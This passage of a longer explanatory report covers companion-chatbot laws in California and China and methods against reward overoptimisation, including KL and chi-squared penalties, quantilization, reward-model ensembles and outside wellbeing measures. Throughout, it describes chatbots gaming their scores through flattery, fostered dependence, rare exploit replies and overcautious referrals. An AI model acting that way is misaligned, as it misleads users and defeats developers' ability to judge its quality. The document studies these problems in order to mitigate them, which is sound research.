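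SB 243's protocol requirement is a hard limit on the operator's procedures more than on individual replies. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation but sets no minimum recall, so an operator whose classifier misses half of all suicidal messages might still have a protocol that meets the law's wording. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because it can rise when detection improves, when more users are in distress, or when a chatbot gives out a hotline number at every mention of sadness. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

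California's companion chatbot law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) notes that the distinction may not always be clear for systems with several purposes.

SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, replaces SB 243's special duties towards minors, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Operators will have to establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child will be able to use a companion chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications. Only a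 parent will be able to change these settings. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

From January 2027, operators will also have to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children or flattering them out of proportion to the context, according to National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* A limit on flattery requires a judgement about each conversation, while a time limit needs only a clock and a reliable way to tell who is a child. A company that automates those judgements will face the classifier errors described above. The law also requires independent child safety audits, which provide some outside scrutiny, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*.

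China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, protect adults as well. They cover services that simulate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 prohibits providers from catering to users so excessively that it causes dependence or addiction and damages users' real relationships. Article 10 also prohibits providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service, according to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

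Article 10 is unusual because it restricts what a company may optimise for, as well as what its chatbot may say. It could be hard to enforce, because a company that rewards long conversations can say that its goal is satisfied users, and a regulator would need to see the company's training rewards and release metrics to argue otherwise. Providers must audit their algorithms, but the list of subjects for the required safety assessment includes training data and time spent, but not training rewards.

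More concrete provisions require providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid them from prolonging the conversation to obstruct the exit. This appears to ban the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps, such as promising one more thing after a goodbye. Providers must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, providers must display a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. Help Net Security observes that most rules of this kind rely on telling users they are dealing with a machine.

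Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes Chen Liang, a law school dean, who expects the rules to move companies away from maximising immersion and excessive engagement. The fines alone may not be enough. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. A large company could treat that as a cost of business, and the fine would then work much like a small weight on safety in a composite score. In serious cases, the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service, which extra engagement can't offset.

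## Limiting optimisation and measuring outside the score

A gate or a constraint protects users only from harms that its classifier detects. To reduce other harms, a developer can optimise the score less strongly, combine its components so that extreme values count for less, or retrain the score as the chatbot changes. The score will still be imperfect, so to find out whether users are better off, the developer also needs an *outside measure*, which is a measurement of the goal that isn't part of the score.

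### KL penalties and early stopping

A reward model is most reliable on replies like those in its training data, which usually resemble what the original model writes. The KL penalty therefore subtracts β × ln(new probability / old probability) from each reply's reward. The penalty is 2.3β for a reply that has become ten times as likely and 6.9β for one that has become a thousand times as likely.

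Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the penalty on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They used a larger reward model to judge true quality, as in the OpenAI experiments of 2022. When they deliberately made a quarter of the training labels wrong, a β of 0.2 prevented overoptimisation but significantly reduced final quality.

The KL penalty can fail when the score has heavy-tailed errors, because a policy can then get a very high average reward from a reply it almost never sends. Suppose the original model writes a certain meaningless reply once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. If training makes the model send it once in a thousand times, the average reward rises by about 10 points even if no other reply improves, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. With normally distributed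 scores, that much divergence could raise the average by at most 0.11 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues think capping the divergence, or adjusting β to hold it at a target, is likely to end this way. Once a policy reaches the permitted divergence, it can still raise its reward by making the rare exploit more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary responses fall. In the search of an open reward model described earlier, they found no exploit extreme enough for this.

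Early stopping ends training before true quality falls. The score keeps rising after that point, so someone has to measure quality separately to know when to stop. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to write short stories and research plans. In some runs, they checked quality every 50 steps with about 100 assessments from a stronger model, which stood in for a human expert. When the score was not updated, quality peaked within a few hundred steps, but the exact point could differ a lot between runs, so a developer can't rely on a stopping point found in an earlier run. Ye and Benton also found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, which is a good reason to keep earlier versions of the model.

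If each check has a hundred assessments with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a real decline of two points could easily go unnoticed.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a warning sign that needs no expert. They found that replies which exploit the score tend to lie far from the original model's replies in their reward model's internal representation, so they track the share of these outliers and suggest stopping training when it rises. The pattern held for four language models and 15 datasets. This measure probably detects repetitive or overcautious text better than flattery, since the original model may already flatter people often enough for a flattering reply to look normal.

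### Quantilization

In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed choosing at random among the good options instead of always taking the best one. A *quantilizer* ranks replies by score, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one with probability proportional to how often the original model would have written it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives the formal definition. Apart from ties at the cutoff, each reply in the top group gets its original probability divided by f, and every other reply gets zero.

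No reply can therefore become more than 1/f times as likely as before. Let p(y) be the original probability of reply y and h(y) the harm it does, which can't be negative. Then

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(y)/f) × h(y) = (1/f) × original expected harm

The bound holds however badly the score ranks the replies, and nobody has to know which replies are harmful.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 is harmful flattery, and the score always ranks it first. A quantilizer with f = 0.1 sends it at most 1% of the time. A chatbot could apply this rule by writing 100 drafts and sending a random one of the ten highest-scoring. If it sent the top draft instead, users would get the flattery 9.5% of the time.

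Choosing the best of ten drafts also makes each reply at most ten times as likely, so it has the same bound. But the quantilizer achieves a higher average score under that bound. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's replies average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten.

The bound is useless when the harm is already common. If one draft in ten is flattery, the top tenth could all be flattery. The bound also weakens quickly over a conversation. When harm depends on a series of replies, as with a delusion that builds up, the 1/f factors for each reply multiply, so after three replies with f = 0.1 the harmful series could be 1,000 times as likely as before.

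*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if you can't trust any particular apple. It also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review of safety methods for advanced AI, doubts that the method is worth the lost performance, because it holds a system back even where the score is right. This objection may be weaker for everyday conversation, where a reply in the top tenth is often nearly as good as the best one, but writing 100 drafts for every message would still be expensive.

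### A penalty that grows faster

How far a score can safely be optimised should depend on how good the score is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a *correlated proxy* as a score that has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of the original policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the score leaves the true reward below what the original policy achieved. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed block the motorway entrances, which keeps traffic on the motorway fast and leaves everyone else waiting on the ramps.

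Their penalty uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which for replies is

χ² = Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1

where p(y) is the new probability and q(y) the old one. They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations under the original policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the guarantee drops to −0.25, so users could be worse off. A less accurate score needs a heavier penalty, and the formula gives the weight.

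The chi-squared (χ²) divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy makes rare replies common. In the example of the meaningless reply with 10,000 points, the KL divergence is about 0.006 and χ² is about 1.0. For ordinary changes, the new penalty is only moderately larger. Moving two equally likely replies to a 90% and 10% split gives a KL divergence of 0.37 and a χ² of 0.64.

For a language model, the chi-squared penalty had a small measured advantage over the KL penalty. The original model had a true reward of 16.37, and training on the proxy without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94 with less variation between runs. A larger reward model again supplied the "true" reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit this model too.

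The more important result for chatbots may come from a simulation of diabetes care. Penalising changes to single insulin doses didn't help, because slightly lower doses added up to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalising unusual glucose levels as well as unusual doses worked much better. A chatbot that becomes a little more agreeable in each reply could similarly lead a user into a state that the original model would rarely have produced. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between penalising single actions and penalising the states they lead to to matter once companies train on whole conversations. To estimate r, as the theorem requires, a company must also measure the true reward on at least some ordinary conversations.

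### Taking the lowest of several scores

If one reward model overrates a reply by accident, others may not. Suppose five reward models give a bad reply scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 6.0, and all five give a good reply 2.5. The bad reply has the higher average, 2.76, but its lowest score is 1.8, so a chatbot that compares the lowest scores sends the good reply. Another rule subtracts part of the variance from the average. Subtracting half the variance lowers the bad reply's score to 1.44, while the good reply stays at 2.5 because its scores don't vary.

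Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 replies, they saw no overoptimisation with either rule for combining the models' scores. Final quality was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A penalty weight (β) of 0.01 was enough, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and it did not noticeably reduce quality.

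Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) are less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared two groups of reward models. Models in the first group differed only in the last stage of training, while those in the second also differed in the random choices made during pretraining, the long first stage on general text. All the models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 replies, their choices differed more than half the time. Ensembles of models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining, but each member has to be pretrained separately, which is expensive.

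Even in the varied ensembles, the models shared some errors. They all gave high scores to certain wordy replies that didn't answer the question, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused standard formats. Taking the lowest score doesn't help when every score is too high. If annotators like flattery, five reward models trained on their choices will probably all reward it, and their agreement may even make the developers more confident.

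Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score worked less well than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation. The level of each reward model's scores is arbitrary, so if one model happens to score every reply in a conversation three points lower than the others, its score will usually determine the lowest score alone. The researchers therefore trained their models to keep scores centred near zero.

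*UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, describes two kinds of ensemble that take less computing time. One kind has members that share most of one network, and the other averages several models' parameters into a single model. However, members that share more of a network are also more likely to make the same mistakes.

### Diminishing returns on each component

An ensemble combines several estimates of the same thing. A composite score combines different things, and there the main danger is that a very high value for one component makes up for a bad value for another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce this danger by replacing each component's reward r with

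u = ln( 1 / (1 + e^(reference − r)) )

and adding up the results. The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator would prefer the reply to a reference reply that is already good enough. Below the reference, u rises almost one point for every point of r. Far above it, u hardly rises at all.

Suppose annotators would prefer one reply to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on the raw rewards multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about ten. Training on u multiplies it by only 1.01, which is sensible because a reward model can hardly distinguish two such replies.

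Adding the transformed components is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the total measures how likely a reply is to be good in every respect, provided the judgements are independent. In an example from the paper, one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced reply by a factor of about 1.8 (0.81/0.45). OpenAI similarly multiplies helpfulness and safety scores.

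Two invented replies show how the method handles flattery. An honest reply scores 1 point above the engagement reference and 2 points above the safety reference. A flattering reply scores 5 points above the engagement reference and 1 point below the safety reference. The raw totals are 3 for the honest reply and 4 for the flattering one, so the flattering reply wins. The transformed totals are −0.44 and −1.32, so the honest reply wins. But if the safety model fails to detect the flattery and scores that reply 2 points above the reference too, its transformed total is −0.13 and it wins again. Training would then favour the flattering reply by a factor of about 1.4, instead of 55 with raw rewards, so the damage would be slower, but a chatbot that always sends the highest-scoring draft would still send the flattering reply.

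In experiments with a small Google model, training on the transformed sum did better than training on the best of nine weighted sums at making replies both helpful and harmless, according to the scores of a larger reward model not used in training. In separate tests, transforming the reward also reduced two shortcuts: turning answers into lists when the model was trained only for helpfulness, and telling people to consult a professional when it was trained only for harmlessness. Using the same reference in the formula for every prompt made results worse, because the level of the raw scores is arbitrary. Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference separately for each prompt, for example at the score that 85% of the original model's replies fall below. A chatbot company would have to decide how much engagement is enough, much as it would when setting a proxy point.

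### Retraining the score as the chatbot changes

A reward model goes out of date because training changes the replies it has to judge. The obvious response is to collect new judgements on the latest replies and train a new reward model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process, using a larger reward model in place of annotators. The gap between the score and true quality narrowed with each round. When training moved the model far from its starting point, true quality collapsed in the first round but held up in later ones. The gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

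Two choices made a large difference. Keeping all the old judgements worked better than using only the newest or taking a sample of the same size from every round. Starting each round from the original model was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, a model that had learned to exploit an early score often failed to recover, even with a better score. A company that updates its product every few weeks has reason to start from the current version, because doing so is cheaper and keeps whatever users have come to like, but it may also keep the flattery.

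The form of the new judgements also matters. Ye and Benton's expert model wrote out its reasons before giving a score. For stories, a proxy trained on these written assessments achieved about 80% of the possible improvement with up to 20 times fewer assessments than direct training on the expert's scores, and all of it with three times fewer. For research plans, it achieved the full improvement with ten times fewer. A proxy trained only on the scores started to mislead the story writer within 200 steps of every update. Putting the expert's guidance in the proxy's instructions, without retraining it, achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert may be less consistent than a model.

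These results suggest that a company should ask reviewers to explain what is wrong with a conversation as well as rate it. But new judgements from the same source repeat that source's mistakes. If users keep approving of flattery, retraining the score only makes it better at predicting their approval. Wang and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey of reward hacking that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

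### Measuring what happens to users

Most of these experiments judged success with a model that was not used in training. Keeping a measure out of the score isn't enough if it has the same errors as the score. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger judge that was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. They worried that it might share the reward models' errors, so they added a second judge that was not trained on that data. For a chatbot, a good outside measure would use information that neither the rating button nor the safety classifier records.

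A delayed survey could ask users, a week after a conversation, whether the advice worked out and whether they saw a doctor as planned. Questions about events are better than questions about satisfaction, because a user can remain pleased with bad advice. Such surveys are cheap per person but need many responses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in good outcomes from 80% to 79%, a company would need about 25,500 answers for each version. If 5% of users reply, that means sending over half a million invitations per version.

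Survey respondents are also unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of users came to harm, and 1% of them answered the survey, compared with 5% of the rest. Only about 2% of respondents would then be people who came to harm. If the answers became a training target, the chatbot could learn to lower people's expectations or persuade them that things had gone well.

Expert reviewers, such as psychiatrists, could read whole conversations and notice patterns that aren't visible in any single reply. However, a million-word transcript like Allan Brooks's takes about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Random sampling can also miss rare harms, since a sample of 500 conversations has only a 39% chance of including a problem that affects one in 1,000. Reviewers can sample suspicious conversations more heavily and weight the results to correct for this, but they then depend on a classifier to identify those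 conversations. They also know nothing about the user beyond what the user typed, and they may be overcautious because nobody blames them for a needless referral. Reading private conversations requires consent, and people who consent may differ from those who don't.

Expert judgement can also become less reliable when it is used as a target. When Ye and Benton trained models directly on their expert's scores for long enough, the models' writing lost its variety, and the researchers had to stop training early.

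The worst effects of a chatbot may occur among the people who use it most, and an overall average hides them. If wellbeing falls by 10 points among the heaviest 1% of users and stays the same for everyone else, the average falls by only 0.1. A company can easily identify heavy users from its logs, but it would have to ask them about sleep, loneliness and time with friends. Comparing them with light users would be misleading, since lonely people may already use the chatbot more. A better test would select heavy users by their past use and randomly assign them to the old or new version. This misses people who become heavy users because of the new version, so the company should also count them. Managers who had to improve this group's figures could do so by driving away its unhappiest members.

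Long-running comparison groups address a different weakness of A/B tests, which compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose ten updates each lower wellbeing by half a point, and each test can detect only changes of two points or more. Every update passes, and users end up five points worse off. Keeping a random 1% of users on the original version throughout would reveal the difference, as long as the company measures wellbeing in both groups.

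To compare a new model with an old one, the company has to keep the old one running for some users, who then miss real improvements, including safety fixes. Some of them will leave, and if dissatisfied users leave one group at a higher rate than the other, the comparison is no longer fair. The old version may also be a poor standard. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled GPT-4o back to an earlier version that was itself sycophantic. A team whose bonus depended on beating the old version could also let that version's servers become slow.

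Chai, Meta and OpenAI report no results of this kind in their accounts of their training and A/B tests. OpenAI's four-week study with MIT comes closest, because it measured loneliness and dependence, but it didn't compare an old model with a new one.

A company can weaken an outside measure without training on it, by changing and retesting the chatbot until a version passes. Suppose a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing a release test by luck. If the team makes small changes and tests twenty equally harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To reduce this risk, the company can limit the number of attempts, use new participants each time, and have people who don't report to the product team run the test. It can also keep one measure out of release decisions and use it only to check afterwards whether the others still work.
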